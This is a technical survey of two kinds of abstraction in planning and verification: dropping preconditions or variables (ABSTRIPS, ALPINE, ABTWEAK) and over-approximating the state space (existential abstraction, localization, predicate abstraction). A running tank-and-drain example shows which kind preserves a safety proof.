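# Dropping variables or over-approximating: two kinds of abstraction in planning and verification, and which one a safety proof needs

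## Abstract models and what a safety proof needs from them

In computer science, an abstract model is a simplified description of a system, used in place of a more detailed one, the concrete model. Automated planning and model checking both depend on such models. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, computes sequences of actions that lead to a goal, for instance for robots, spacecraft or delivery fleets. Model checking searches all the possible behaviours of a design, such as a chip or a communication protocol, for errors. Both become difficult for large systems because a system with $n$ yes-or-no variables has $2^n$ possible states. Grumberg, in *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions*, reports hardware designs with more than a million registers, which have too many states for any program to visit one by one. Planners and model checkers therefore work on smaller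 models. They leave out details for different reasons, and an omission that is harmless when searching for a plan can invalidate a proof of safety.

### States, actions and paths

A state assigns a value to every variable of the model. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which give some variables new values. This format goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each action by a precondition, a list of statements that become true and a list of statements that stop being true. Anything on neither list stays the same. This removed the need, present in an earlier system, for a separate axiom for every fact that an action does not change, such as the position of a box while the robot walks past it. But if a modeller forgets an effect, the model silently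 treats the affected variable as unchanged.

Many later planning formalisms add conditional effects, which occur only if some condition holds when the action is taken. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) defines each effect as a condition, a variable and a new value. If the condition holds in the state before the action, the variable takes the new value. Variables that no effect changes keep their old values.

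States and actions form a graph, with an arrow from one state to another wherever an action leads from the first to the second. A path is a sequence of states that follows the arrows. *Implicit Abstraction Heuristics* (Katz and Domshlak, 2014) defines a plan as any path from the initial state to a goal state.

### A tank, a drain and a key

The running example is a tank whose level $L$ is low, high or overflow, and whose drain $D$ is clear or blocked. Filling the tank requires a key $K$, which the operator either holds or does not. That gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ states.

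| Step | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| fetch | none | $K$ becomes held |
| fill | $K$ = held | if $L$ = low, $L$ becomes high; if $L$ = high and $D$ = blocked, $L$ becomes overflow |
| clog (variant B only) | none | $D$ becomes blocked |

Both conditions of "fill" refer to the state before the step, so a single fill never takes the tank from low to overflow. If the drain is clear, filling a high tank changes nothing, because the surplus runs off. The system starts with a low level, a clear drain and no key. The bad states are the four in which $L$ = overflow.

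In variant A, nothing changes $D$. In variant B, the drain can clog at any time. The clog is an outside event that nobody chooses, and it has no probability in the model. At each point any available step may come next, and a proof has to cover every possibility. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism.

Variant A is safe. The drain starts clear, no step changes it, and the only effect that causes an overflow requires a blocked drain. So "the drain is clear and the tank has not overflowed" holds at the start, and every step preserves it. A search confirms that only three of the twelve states are reachable: low without the key, low with the key, and high with the key, all with a clear drain.

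Variant B is unsafe, and the sequence fetch, fill, clog, fill shows it:

$$(\text{low, clear, no key}) \to (\text{low, clear, held}) \to (\text{high, clear, held}) \to (\text{high, blocked, held}) \to (\text{overflow, blocked, held})$$

No shorter sequence reaches an overflow, because the tank needs two fills, the first fill needs the key, and the drain must clog before the second fill. The drain may also clog earlier, even before the operator fetches the key.

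### Some path or all paths

If the goal is a high tank, the sequence fetch, fill is a plan. Planning requires only that some path to the goal exists, so it does not matter how many other sequences fail to reach it. Planning also usually assumes that only the actions in the plan change the world, as Bauer and Haslum state for classical planning. Variant A satisfies this assumption, but variant B does not.

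A safety claim covers all paths. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard formal account. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. A property $P$ is a safety property if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and no continuation can repair it. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$, the condition is

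$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P .$$

"The tank never overflows" fits this definition because nothing that follows the fifth state of the sequence above can make the claim true again. "The tank is high at some point" does not fit, because an execution in which the level has stayed low for a thousand steps may still satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider call claims of the second kind liveness properties. These also concern every execution, unlike the planner's question.

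The definition also covers properties that depend on more than the current state. First-come-first-served service is a safety property, and whether a server violates it depends on the order of earlier requests. Adding a component that tracks the relevant history to the model turns such a violation into a bad state. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, build these components as automata that read the execution state by state and get stuck exactly when the bad thing happens, so the bad state is the one in which the automaton is stuck. A narrower meaning therefore loses little generality, and the report uses it from here on: a safety property is the claim that no path from the initial state reaches a bad state.

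The two questions call for the same search, because safety fails exactly when some path leads to a bad state. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, describe earlier work by Albarghouthi and colleagues that uses a planner for this search. The negation of the safety property becomes the planner's goal, and any plan it finds is a counterexample. Given the goal $L$ = overflow, a planner working on variant B would return fetch, fill, clog, fill (or one of its reorderings), and on variant A it would report that no plan exists. Users of a planner rely on the answer that a path exists, while users of a safety proof rely on the answer that none does.

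Shrinah and Eder object to checking all paths when a planner will use the model. Their example is a microwave oven. Starting it with the door open leads to an error state, which an ordinary model checker reports as a violation. But a planner whose goal is hot food would never choose that path, because it does not lead to the goal. The planner would close the door first. They argue that such reports push designers to restrict a model that was fine, and propose counting a violation only if it occurs in a plan that reaches the goal and contains no shorter plan.

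Variant B passes that test when the goal is a high tank, because an overflowed tank never returns to high and so no path through an overflow ends at the goal. This verdict is correct if the operator fetches the key, fills the tank once and never touches it again, but wrong if the operator comes back to fill it the next day, because the drain may have clogged by then. Restricting attention to sensible plans is legitimate only if the planner controls everything that happens during the period the safety claim covers.

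### Extra behaviours and missing behaviours

An abstraction map $\alpha$ sends each concrete state to the abstract state that represents it, and usually several concrete states share one abstract state. Whoever builds the abstract model must also decide which transitions to include between abstract states. In *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*, Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik distinguish two main kinds of abstract model. An over-approximation has every behaviour of the concrete model and may have others. An under-approximation has only behaviours of the concrete model and may lack some of them.

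A model is an over-approximation if, for every concrete path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ from the initial state, the sequence $\alpha(s_0), \alpha(s_1), \dots, \alpha(s_n)$ is a path of the abstract model. An abstract state is bad if it represents at least one bad concrete state. If a concrete path ended in a bad state $s_n$, its image would be an abstract path ending in $\alpha(s_n)$, which would also be bad. So if no abstract path reaches a bad state, no concrete path does either, and the concrete model is safe. This argument assumes only that every concrete path has an image in the abstract model.

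In an under-approximation, every abstract path corresponds to a concrete path, so a plan found in the abstract model also exists in the concrete one, provided that an abstract state counts as a goal only when all the concrete states it represents are goals. Under Grumberg's rules for building abstract models, a model that preserves claims that some path exists may drop transitions but never add an unreal one. Preserving claims about all paths requires keeping every real transition, though the model may add others.

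The tank illustrates each kind of error. Forgetting the key in variant A leaves abstract states that record only $L$ and $D$. The abstract state (low, clear) then represents the tank both with and without the key in the operator's hand. Filling is possible in one of those two cases, so an over-approximation must allow it. The six-state model therefore contains a one-step plan for a high tank, "fill", but an operator who tries to follow it has no key and cannot fill the tank. This extra behaviour misleads the planner but does not invalidate the safety proof. The reachable abstract states are (low, clear) and (high, clear), and neither is bad, so the verdict "safe" carries over to the twelve-state tank.

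Extra behaviours can mislead a verifier too. Suppose the real tank is variant A, but a cautious engineer who is unsure about the drain models it as variant B. The model checker reports fetch, fill, clog, fill, which the real tank cannot do. Such a report is usually called a spurious counterexample, or false alarm. Charlton and Huth point out that a bad behaviour in an over-approximating model may be an artefact of the approximation, so the alarm alone does not prove the system unsafe. The engineer loses time, or perhaps fits a drain guard that the tank did not need.

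The consequences are worse when the roles are swapped, so that the real tank is variant B and the model is variant A because nobody thought of the clog. Every path in the model is real, so the plan fetch, fill can still raise the tank to high. A planner using this model misses only the plans that depend on the missing behaviours. But the model also yields a valid proof that its tank never overflows, and this doesn't establish that the real tank is safe, because the proof leaves out the clog.

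A search that stops early also leaves out behaviours, even when the model is complete. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* criticises bounded model checking, which explores executions only up to some length, because it can overlook errors. In variant B, a search limited to three steps finds no overflow because the shortest path to one has four steps.

Some methods keep both kinds of arrow in one model. Nejati and colleagues mark an arrow as definite if every concrete state represented by its starting point can make the move, and as "maybe" if only some can. A question can then be answered true, false or unknown. If the tank model leaves out the drain, filling a high tank leads to an overflow only by a "maybe" arrow, because the outcome depends on the drain. "Unknown" is less welcome than "safe", but it reflects the information lost by the omission.

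### What a model may leave out

Planners use over-approximations as well. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) relies on the fact that if the abstract system has no plan, the concrete system has none either. A plan found in the abstract system must still be checked against the concrete one. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) explains to people why a planning problem has no solution, using abstractions that keep every valid plan. Katz and Domshlak study abstractions that estimate the remaining cost to a goal, where the abstract cost must never exceed the real one. They contrast this with verification, which requires that whenever there is a path between two concrete states, there is also a path between their abstract counterparts.

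The deeper difference is that a plan can be checked by replaying it step by step in the concrete model, but a safety proof cannot. Planners in the tradition of ABSTRIPS, a system from 1974, can therefore tolerate abstract plans that fail, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) recommends treating such a plan as a hint for the search and not as a solution. A reported path to a bad state can be replayed too, but the verdict "no path reaches a bad state" comes with no path to replay, so its validity for the concrete model depends entirely on how the two models relate.

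What may a model leave out if "safe in the model" is to imply "safe"? The question arises for chips and aircraft software, and also in guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that seeks proofs about AI systems relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. A trivial answer is to merge all twelve states of the tank into a single abstract state with an arrow to itself, which leaves out no behaviour. Grumberg calls such an extreme abstraction correct but meaningless. Its only state represents the overflow along with everything else, so the check raises an alarm for both variant A and variant B. A useful model must be small, keep every path to danger and add few false ones.

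## ABSTRIPS and planning with fewer preconditions

Researchers turned to smaller models to make planning faster. If a planner can choose among $b$ actions at each step and the goal is $\ell$ steps away, a plain search may try on the order of $b^\ell$ sequences, and much of that effort goes into details. For example, a robot carrying a box across a building must choose a route and open some doors. A planner that works on both at once may work out how to open every door along a route that turns out to be a dead end. ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti published in 1974 as an extension of STRIPS, plans the route first and then the doors.

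In *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, Bäckström and Jonsson call this use of abstraction "refinement" because the planner extends an abstract plan into a concrete one. The other main use is to produce cost estimates of the kind Katz and Domshlak study.

### How ABSTRIPS finds a plan

In ABSTRIPS, each precondition of each action has a number, its criticality. The user first ranks the kinds of condition in the domain, for instance "the robot is in a certain room" above "a door is open". Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* summarises how the program then turns this ranking into criticalities. Conditions that no action can change, such as which rooms a door connects, get the highest criticality. For each of the others, the program assumes that everything ranked above it already holds and checks whether a few steps would then achieve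 it. If not, the condition gets the second-highest criticality. The rest get lower values, in the user's order.

In the original STRIPS domain, where a robot pushes boxes between rooms and opens and closes doors, the procedure yields four levels. The top level contains the unchangeable facts. The second contains the conditions about which room something is in, along with a few about doors and about being next to things. The third contains the remaining door conditions, and the fourth contains the remaining "next to" conditions. An open door usually counts as a detail because a robot in the right room can open a door in a step or two.

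Planning then runs from the top level down:

1. The planner looks for a complete plan while ignoring all but the most critical preconditions.
2. It restores the preconditions of the next level. Some steps of the plan may now lack a condition they need.
3. It inserts further actions to supply the missing conditions.
4. When every restored precondition holds, it moves down another level, and it stops once the plan satisfies all preconditions.
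5. If it cannot complete the plan at some level, it returns to the level above and looks for a different plan there.

Suppose the goal for the tank in variant A is a high level, and the precondition "$K$ = held" has a low criticality. The abstract level again yields the one-step plan "fill", which fails because the operator lacks the key. When the planner restores the precondition, it inserts "fetch" before "fill", which gives a correct two-step plan.

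Repair can also fail. Suppose the tank has a second valve with its own key, and somebody has lost the key to the first. An abstract plan that uses the first valve then can't be completed, and the planner has to return to the abstract level and choose the other valve. This is called backtracking, and most of the later theory is about how to avoid it.

### Fewer preconditions or a smaller language

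The planner ABSTRIPS simplified a problem only by ignoring preconditions. It left the states, the effects, the initial state and the goal unchanged, though later accounts often describe it as deleting unimportant details from the problem. Models that delete a term everywhere came with Josh Tenenberg's work in the late 1980s and with ALPINE, Knoblock's program for building hierarchies. Knoblock calls the ABSTRIPS models relaxed and the later kind reduced.

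Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, define both kinds formally. Let $C$ be the set of critical variables, and let $x|_C$ stand for the part of $x$ that mentions only variables in $C$. An action $a$ with preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$ and effects $\text{post}(a)$ becomes

$$\langle \text{pre}(a)|_C,\ \text{post}(a) \rangle \quad \text{in a relaxed model}, \qquad \langle \text{pre}(a)|_C,\ \text{post}(a)|_C \rangle \quad \text{in a reduced one}.$$

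A reduced model also restricts the initial state and the goal to $C$. The two definitions differ by a few symbols, but Bäckström and Jonsson find that the methods have fundamentally different computational properties.

If a planner relaxes the tank model by ignoring the key precondition, the model still has twelve states, and "fetch" still changes $K$, although no action needs the key any more. If the planner deletes $K$, six states remain and "fetch" does nothing. The difference matters when the goal mentions the key. If there is also a step "return", which puts the key back on its hook, and the goal is a high tank with the key on the hook, the relaxed model again gives the plan "fill". This appears to meet both parts of the goal because the key never leaves the hook. Refinement then inserts "fetch", which takes the key off the hook, and the planner has to detect this and add "return". With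 the reduced model, the abstract level deals only with the water. At the next level the planner handles both requirements on the key together, so it can put "fetch" before "fill" and "return" after it without undoing any part of the goal it had already achieved.

A relaxed model can treat the same kind of condition as essential for one action and a detail for another, because criticality belongs to a precondition of a particular action. In the robot domain, for example, ABSTRIPS spreads the "next to" conditions over two levels. Deleting a variable is less flexible in this respect, since it removes the variable from all actions at once.

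### Why every concrete plan has an abstract counterpart

If a problem has a concrete plan, it also has a plan at every abstract level, so ignoring preconditions can't make a solvable problem look unsolvable. ABSTRIPS would be of little use without this guarantee, which Yang and Tenenberg call the upward solution property in *ABTWEAK*.

Let $\text{pre}'(a) \subseteq \text{pre}(a)$ be the preconditions that the abstract model keeps, and take a concrete plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that passes through the states $s_0, \dots, s_n$. All of $\text{pre}(a_1)$ holds in $s_0$, so $\text{pre}'(a_1)$ holds there too, and the abstract model allows $a_1$. The effects of $a_1$ are unchanged, so it leads to $s_1$. Repeating the argument for each action brings the abstract model to $s_n$, which satisfies the goal. Every path of the concrete model is therefore a path of the abstract model, so the abstract model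 is an over-approximation. The argument depends on unchanged effects, so it does not by itself cover deleting a variable that determines an action's effects.

The abstract level often has a shorter plan too. In an example from Yang and Tenenberg, a robot picks up a box, carries it to a door, sets it down, opens the door, picks the box up again and goes through. Once the planner ignores whether the door is open, it can remove three of these steps (setting down, opening and picking up again) and still have a correct abstract plan. In the tank example, the same pruning turns "fetch, fill" into "fill".

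The converse fails, so an abstract plan may have no concrete counterpart. Without the extra "return" step, no concrete plan can raise the tank to high and leave the key on its hook, because filling requires the key and nothing puts it back. In the relaxed model, "fill" is still a plan for this goal. Tenenberg called the guarantee that an abstract plan implies a concrete one the downward solution property. According to Knoblock, this property is difficult to guarantee for any model that drops information, since actions then apply in situations where they would not apply in the original.

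The upward solution property also means that if a relaxed model has no plan, the concrete model has none either. A failed search for an overflow in the relaxed variant A therefore proves a small safety property, that the concrete model cannot overflow.

ABTWEAK extends the method to TWEAK, David Chapman's planner, which leaves the order of steps open wherever it can. Yang and Tenenberg prove a stronger guarantee for ABTWEAK, the monotonic property. Every solvable problem has a chain of plans, one for each level, in which each plan keeps the steps of the plan above it and the links between them. A step that supplies a condition another step needs therefore still supplies it at lower levels. This holds however the user assigns the criticalities, so a planner can discard any refinement that breaks such a link without losing the ability to find a plan. *On the Implementation and Evaluation of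 AbTweak* (Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, 1995) describes a working version that serves as a test bed for studying and teaching these methods.

The monotonic property guarantees that a good chain exists, but a planner can still miss it. If the planner finishes one level before it starts the next, as ABSTRIPS does, it may pick an abstract plan that has no completion. TWEAK has no general way to detect this and can go on searching forever, even though another abstract plan would have worked. Yang and Tenenberg conclude that the planner has to divide its effort among the abstract plans, working on each for a while in turn.

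### ALPINE and ordered monotonicity

How much can a hierarchy save? Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, give a simple calculation. Suppose a hierarchy has $n$ levels and each refinement makes the plan $k$ times longer, so that the final plan has $\ell = k^n$ steps. Filling one gap in a plan means searching for $k$ steps, which costs about $b^k$. There are $1 + k + \dots + k^{n-1}$ gaps to fill on the way down, so the total cost is about

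$$b^k \cdot \frac{k^n - 1}{k - 1}$$

instead of $b^\ell$. With three actions to choose from, a plan of sixteen steps and four levels that each double the length, that is 135 sequences instead of 43 million. If $k$ stays fixed while plans get longer, the cost grows only in proportion to $\ell$. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, an earlier paper by Knoblock, had already shown that refinement can reduce an exponential search to a linear one.

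The calculation assumes that every gap is short, that the planner can fill each one independently, and that it never has to backtrack. Since nobody can guarantee this in general, Knoblock looked for a property that a program could check in advance. He chose ordered monotonicity, which requires that no refinement of an abstract plan changes any condition at the abstract level. Knoblock compares it to designing a house, where the layout comes before the electrical outlets. This order only helps if choosing the outlets never forces a change in the layout.

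ALPINE builds hierarchies with this property by working backwards from the goal. For each condition in the goal, it finds the actions that can achieve it and draws arrows from the condition to each of those actions' preconditions and other effects. A condition may not lie on a lower level than any condition its arrows point to. ALPINE then treats the preconditions as new goals and repeats the procedure. Conditions in a loop of arrows must share a level. Finally, it sorts the resulting groups so that no arrow points upwards.

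In the tank example, with a high level as the goal, an arrow leads from "$L$ = high" to "$K$ = held" because filling requires the key. No arrow leads back, because fetching the key requires nothing and does not affect the water. ALPINE can therefore plan for the water first and the key afterwards. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The player must clear the smaller discs away before moving a large one, but can move small discs without moving the large ones. ALPINE gives each disc its own abstraction level, with the largest at the top.

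The procedure starts from the goal, so each problem gets its own hierarchy. Doors are details when the goal is to move boxes, but not when the goal requires a certain door to be closed. The program builds each hierarchy in only a few seconds. A person still has to state which effects are the purpose of each action and supply some facts that always hold, such as that an open door is unlocked, so Knoblock slightly overstates the case in describing the method as completely automated.

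Knoblock tested ALPINE's hierarchies with PRODIGY, an existing planner. One test set had 250 random problems from a robot domain with locks and keys, 206 of them solvable. With the hierarchies, PRODIGY solved all 206 in less than 200 seconds each. Without the hierarchies, it took more than three times as long in total and failed to solve some problems within the 600-second limit. On a problem with several locked doors, the hierarchies cut the time from 194.6 to 19.2 seconds and the plan from 76 to 45 steps.

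These gains come from the large problems. Over the whole set, Knoblock found no statistically significant difference in time, because the hierarchy adds more time than it saves on easy problems. For plans of 40 steps or more, the advantage over plain PRODIGY was significant, though PRODIGY did about as well with hand-written search rules as it did with ALPINE. In a second domain, machine-shop scheduling, the advantage was significant for plans of about ten steps or more, and also on the 64 problems that had no solution.

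ALPINE sometimes finds no hierarchy. In a block-stacking task, a natural order would be to place the bottom block first, then the one above it, and so on. But ALPINE groups conditions by what the actions could affect in general, and in this domain every condition could affect every other. All the conditions therefore end up in one group, which leaves nothing to abstract.

### When the hierarchy makes planning slower

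Knoblock also ran PRODIGY with the hierarchy that ABSTRIPS produces. In one problem, the goals include putting box A in room 1, closing the door to that room and getting the robot to room 3. The planner first ignores the preconditions about doors, so it moves the box, closes the door and then sends the robot out through the closed door. At the next level, the robot has to open the door again, which undoes part of the goal, and the planner must either close it once more or start over.

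| Planner | Time (seconds) | Search nodes | Steps in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODIGY alone | 14.5 | 259 | 25 |
| with ALPINE's hierarchy | 10.2 | 114 | 19 |
| with ABSTRIPS's hierarchy | 83.0 | 1,631 | 19 |

The pattern held over 200 random problems from the original robot domain. The ABSTRIPS hierarchy made PRODIGY significantly slower but shortened the plans. ALPINE's hierarchies shortened them further but did not make PRODIGY significantly faster. Knoblock admits that the comparison is not quite fair to ABSTRIPS, because Sacerdoti designed ABSTRIPS for STRIPS, whose best-first search probably recovers from a bad abstract plan with less work than PRODIGY's depth-first search does.

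Knoblock traces the poor result to the way ABSTRIPS assigns criticalities. ABSTRIPS tests whether a few steps can achieve a condition, but it treats the conditions as independent. A robot can open or close a door in a step or two, but if it must leave a room and also have the door closed, it has to act in the right order. The test does not detect when a condition is easy to achieve alone but hard to achieve together with the others.

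ALPINE avoids this kind of interference, but ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that an abstract plan has any refinement. In the robot domain with locks, the planner may choose a route through a door that it cannot unlock. Bacchus and Yang therefore study a different guarantee, the downward refinement property. It holds if, whenever a problem has a concrete plan, every abstract plan can be refined into one. The tank with a high level as its goal has this property, since the planner can always put "fetch" before the first "fill", but the tank with two valves and a lost key does not.

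Few hierarchies in practice have the property, so Bacchus and Yang ask what happens without it. In their model, each abstract plan has $B$ possible refinements at the next level, and each plan is refinable with probability $p$. If $p = 1$, the cost is the one calculated above. If $p$ is below $1/B$, the cost grows at the same rate, because bad plans fail almost at once. Between these values, it grows by a factor of roughly $(pB)^n$, because the planner refines many abstract plans through several levels before they fail. With ten possible refinements and a probability of one half, every additional level multiplies the work by about five. Since $B$ is usually large, most imperfect hierarchies fall into this middle range.

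Even there, hierarchical search would eventually beat plain search on long plans if the gaps stayed short and independent. But when filling one gap interferes with another, the planner has to solve several together, and the advantage can disappear. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK, abstraction helped only where most abstract plans could be refined, and elsewhere it sometimes slowed the planner down. Bacchus and Yang's program HIGHPOINT uses test runs to improve hierarchies from ALPINE, and they report that the improved hierarchies perform significantly better than the originals.

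The model also covers problems that have no concrete plan, which is the case that matters for a safety proof. A high chance of refinement is a disadvantage here, because the planner refines many abstract plans almost to the lowest level before they fail. It must exhaust them all before it can report that no plan exists.

Knoblock's method can also produce plans exponentially longer than the shortest one, as Bäckström and Jonsson showed in 1995. Writing out such a plan takes exponential time, however quickly the planner finds each step. To see how abstraction can favour a long plan, suppose the operator could fill the tank with two buckets of water from a nearby tap, while the key to the valve hangs twenty rooms away. With the key ignored, "fill" takes one step and the buckets take two, so the planner chooses "fill". Refinement then adds the walk through twenty rooms. Because this walk disturbs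 nothing at the abstract level, the planner doesn't reconsider the buckets.

### What a wrong abstract plan costs

Researchers developed all these properties to reduce search. The correctness of the final plan does not depend on any of them, because the planner accepts a plan only after restoring every precondition. A bad abstract plan therefore wastes the user's time and perhaps leads to a longer plan than necessary, but it never leads to a plan that fails in the concrete model.

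If the abstract search finds no plan, the planner stops without examining the concrete model. Only the upward solution property justifies the conclusion that no concrete plan exists.

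## Existential abstraction in model checking

In ABSTRIPS, ignoring preconditions loses no concrete path, because every action keeps its effects. Model checkers, however, can merge states that differ in any chosen variable, including variables that determine what an action does, so they need a rule for adding transitions between abstract states that preserves every concrete path. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) gives a rule that works for every abstraction map.

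Clarke and colleagues needed abstraction because of the size of hardware designs. In 1983 an early model checker verified a communication protocol with 20 states. Ten years later, compact ways of storing large sets of states had raised the limit to more than $10^{100}$ states. By adding abstraction, they verified an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states.

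### One witness is enough

Let $I$ be the set of initial concrete states and $R$ the set of concrete transitions. For an abstraction map $\alpha$, the abstract model has the initial states $\hat I$ and the transitions $\hat R$, where

$$a \in \hat I \iff \exists s:\ \alpha(s) = a \ \text{ and } \ s \in I,$$

$$(a, a') \in \hat R \iff \exists s, s':\ \alpha(s) = a,\ \ \alpha(s') = a' \ \text{ and } \ (s, s') \in R.$$

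As before, an abstract state is bad if at least one of the concrete states it stands for is bad. Computer scientists call this construction existential abstraction because the abstract model includes a move whenever there is at least one corresponding concrete move. If an abstract state stands for a million concrete states and only one of them can make a move, the abstract model still includes it.

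Existential abstraction always gives an over-approximation, because the abstract model contains an image of every concrete path. The proof is by induction along a concrete path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ from an initial state. The abstract state $\alpha(s_0)$ is initial, with $s_0$ as its witness, so it is reachable. If $\alpha(s_i)$ is reachable, then $\alpha(s_{i+1})$ is reachable too, because the concrete step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ is a witness for an arrow from $\alpha(s_i)$ to $\alpha(s_{i+1})$. Therefore, if no bad abstract state is reachable, no bad concrete state is reachable.

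The proof makes no assumption about $\alpha$, so the abstract model is sound even if the map is badly chosen, though it may be useless. Existential abstraction includes only the transitions that the rule requires, so Clarke and colleagues call the result the minimal abstraction for a given map.

### The tank without its drain

Suppose the map drops $D$, leaving six abstract states, one for each combination of level and key. Filling a low tank with the key held raises the level to high whether the drain is clear or blocked. The abstract state (high, held) stands for two concrete states, one with a clear drain and one with a blocked drain. Filling leaves the level high in the first and causes an overflow in the second. Each case is a witness, so "fill" has two arrows from (high, held), one back to itself and one to (overflow, held).

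A model checker then reports the path fetch, fill, fill as a possible overflow in both variants. In variant B, the clog changes only $D$, so it leads from each abstract state back to itself. The same abstract states are therefore reachable in both variants, so no search of the abstract model can distinguish the safe tank from the unsafe one.

The alarm is correct for variant B, although a real overflow also needs the drain to clog before the second fill. It is false for variant A because the witness for the arrow to overflow is the concrete state (high, blocked, held), which the tank never reaches in that variant. The rule allows any concrete state as a witness, even an unreachable one. Forgetting the key instead of the drain had preserved the verdict "safe" for variant A, so the choice of which variable to forget can change the verdict.

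### Which claims carry over

The result extends beyond safety properties. Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* states it in terms of simulation. An abstract model simulates a concrete one if their states can be paired so that three conditions hold. Every initial concrete state has an initial abstract partner. Partners agree on the basic statements that the property mentions, such as "the level is high". If a concrete state $s$ has a successor $t$, then each abstract partner of $s$ has a successor that is a partner of $t$. Under existential abstraction, pairing each concrete state $s$ with $\alpha(s)$ satisfies these conditions, provided that $\alpha$ never merges states that disagree on a basic statement in the property.

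If the abstract model simulates the concrete one, every property in the logic ACTL* that holds in the abstract model also holds in the concrete model. ACTL* formulas express claims about what happens over time, such as that something holds at the next step, always, eventually, or until something else happens. They can quantify over paths only with "on every path". Negation applies only to basic statements, because negating an "on every path" claim would produce an "on some path" claim. Two examples of ACTL* properties are "on every path, the tank never overflows" and "on every path, the server eventually grants each request". The proof again relies on images of paths. If a claim holds on every abstract path, it holds on the image of each concrete path, and therefore on the concrete path as well.

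The implication holds in one direction only, because a property can fail in the abstract model and hold in the concrete one. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, so it always returns to red. If the map merges green and yellow into "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a loop from "go" to itself, and the abstract light can stay at "go" forever. Merging two consecutive states always creates such a loop, so abstraction can easily lose a proof that something eventually happens.

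Claims that some path exists do not carry over from the abstract model, because the abstraction may have added that path. The one-step plan "fill" in the model without the key was such a path. Absence of deadlock, the guarantee that a system can always take another step, does not carry over either. Suppose variant A has no "fetch" step, so an operator without the key can do nothing. If the map drops the key, it merges this stuck state with one in which the operator holds the key and can fill the tank. The merged state has an outgoing arrow, which hides the deadlock. Clarke and colleagues recommend proving the stronger claim that the system makes progress on every path. One of them remarks in a footnote that this is the right thing to prove anyway, because it is better to know that a system will do something useful than that it might.

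If an "on some path" claim holds in the concrete model, it also holds in the abstract one. This extends the upward solution property from the planning literature to arbitrary mergers of states.

### Building the model from the program text

Computing $\hat R$ directly from its definition would require listing every concrete transition, which the abstraction is meant to avoid. Clarke and colleagues therefore compute the abstract model from the program text. They replace each basic operation, such as an addition or a comparison, with an abstract version and combine these versions as the program combines the originals.

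This shortcut may add arrows, because it allows a separate witness for each part of a step. For example, one part of a step might require the drain to be blocked while the other requires it to be clear. No tank can meet both requirements, but if the map drops the drain, each requirement has its own witness, so the abstract model allows the step. The model is still an over-approximation, because it keeps every arrow of the minimal abstraction.

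One of their examples is a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by shifting and adding. They replaced one factor and the result with their remainders after division by a number $m$, and checked that these remainders were what a correct multiplication would give, for $m$ = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers have a common divisor greater than 1, and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 values that fit into 16 bits, so the five remainders together determine the result. They left the other factor intact because its individual bits control when the circuit adds. The whole verification took less than half an hour on a workstation of the time, while checking the same claims on the unabstracted circuit was impractical.

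A circuit that always reported its result as too large would have passed this check. To rule this out, Clarke and colleagues used a second map, which keeps only the approximate size of each number in binary digits. The second check took under a minute. A proof of one design can combine several abstractions, each suited to a different claim.

### Freeing variables and keeping predicates

Localization reduction also avoids listing the concrete states. In *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking*, Barner, Geist and Gringauze credit the method to Robert Kurshan and describe it as completely automatic. It keeps some variables exactly as they are and lets the others take any value at any step. It drops the rules that determine the values of these unconstrained variables but keeps the conditions that mention them.

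If the drain is unconstrained, it may be blocked at one step, clear at the next and blocked again after that. This environment is harsher than variant B, where a blocked drain stays blocked. "Fill" can still cause an overflow when the drain is blocked, and the drain may now be blocked at any step, so filling a high tank can again lead to either high or overflow. The method is sound because the model allows every sequence of drain values, including the real one.

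The program chooses variables by building a graph of how they influence one another and keeping those closest to the property. To prove that the tank never overflows, it might keep $L$ and leave $K$ and $D$ unconstrained. The model checker then finds a false alarm in variant A, and the program restores variables until the alarm disappears. Once it has restored the drain $D$, the proof succeeds, and the key $K$ can stay unconstrained.

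Localization reduction treats each variable as a whole. Predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced, instead keeps the truth values of chosen formulas. With $k$ formulas there are at most $2^k$ abstract states, however many values the variables have. Clarke and colleagues apply a similar idea to a small program whose variables $x$ and $y$ each range over 0, 1 and 2, and whose conditions are $x = y$, $x < y$ and $y = 2$. They group the nine pairs of values by which conditions are true, which gives five groups. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same group.

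No map that simplifies $x$ and $y$ separately could produce these groups, because whether $x = y$ depends on both. Allowing the map to depend on several variables at once gives many more options. Of the 262,144 ways to map the nine combinations to four abstract states, only 64 simplify each variable separately to two values.

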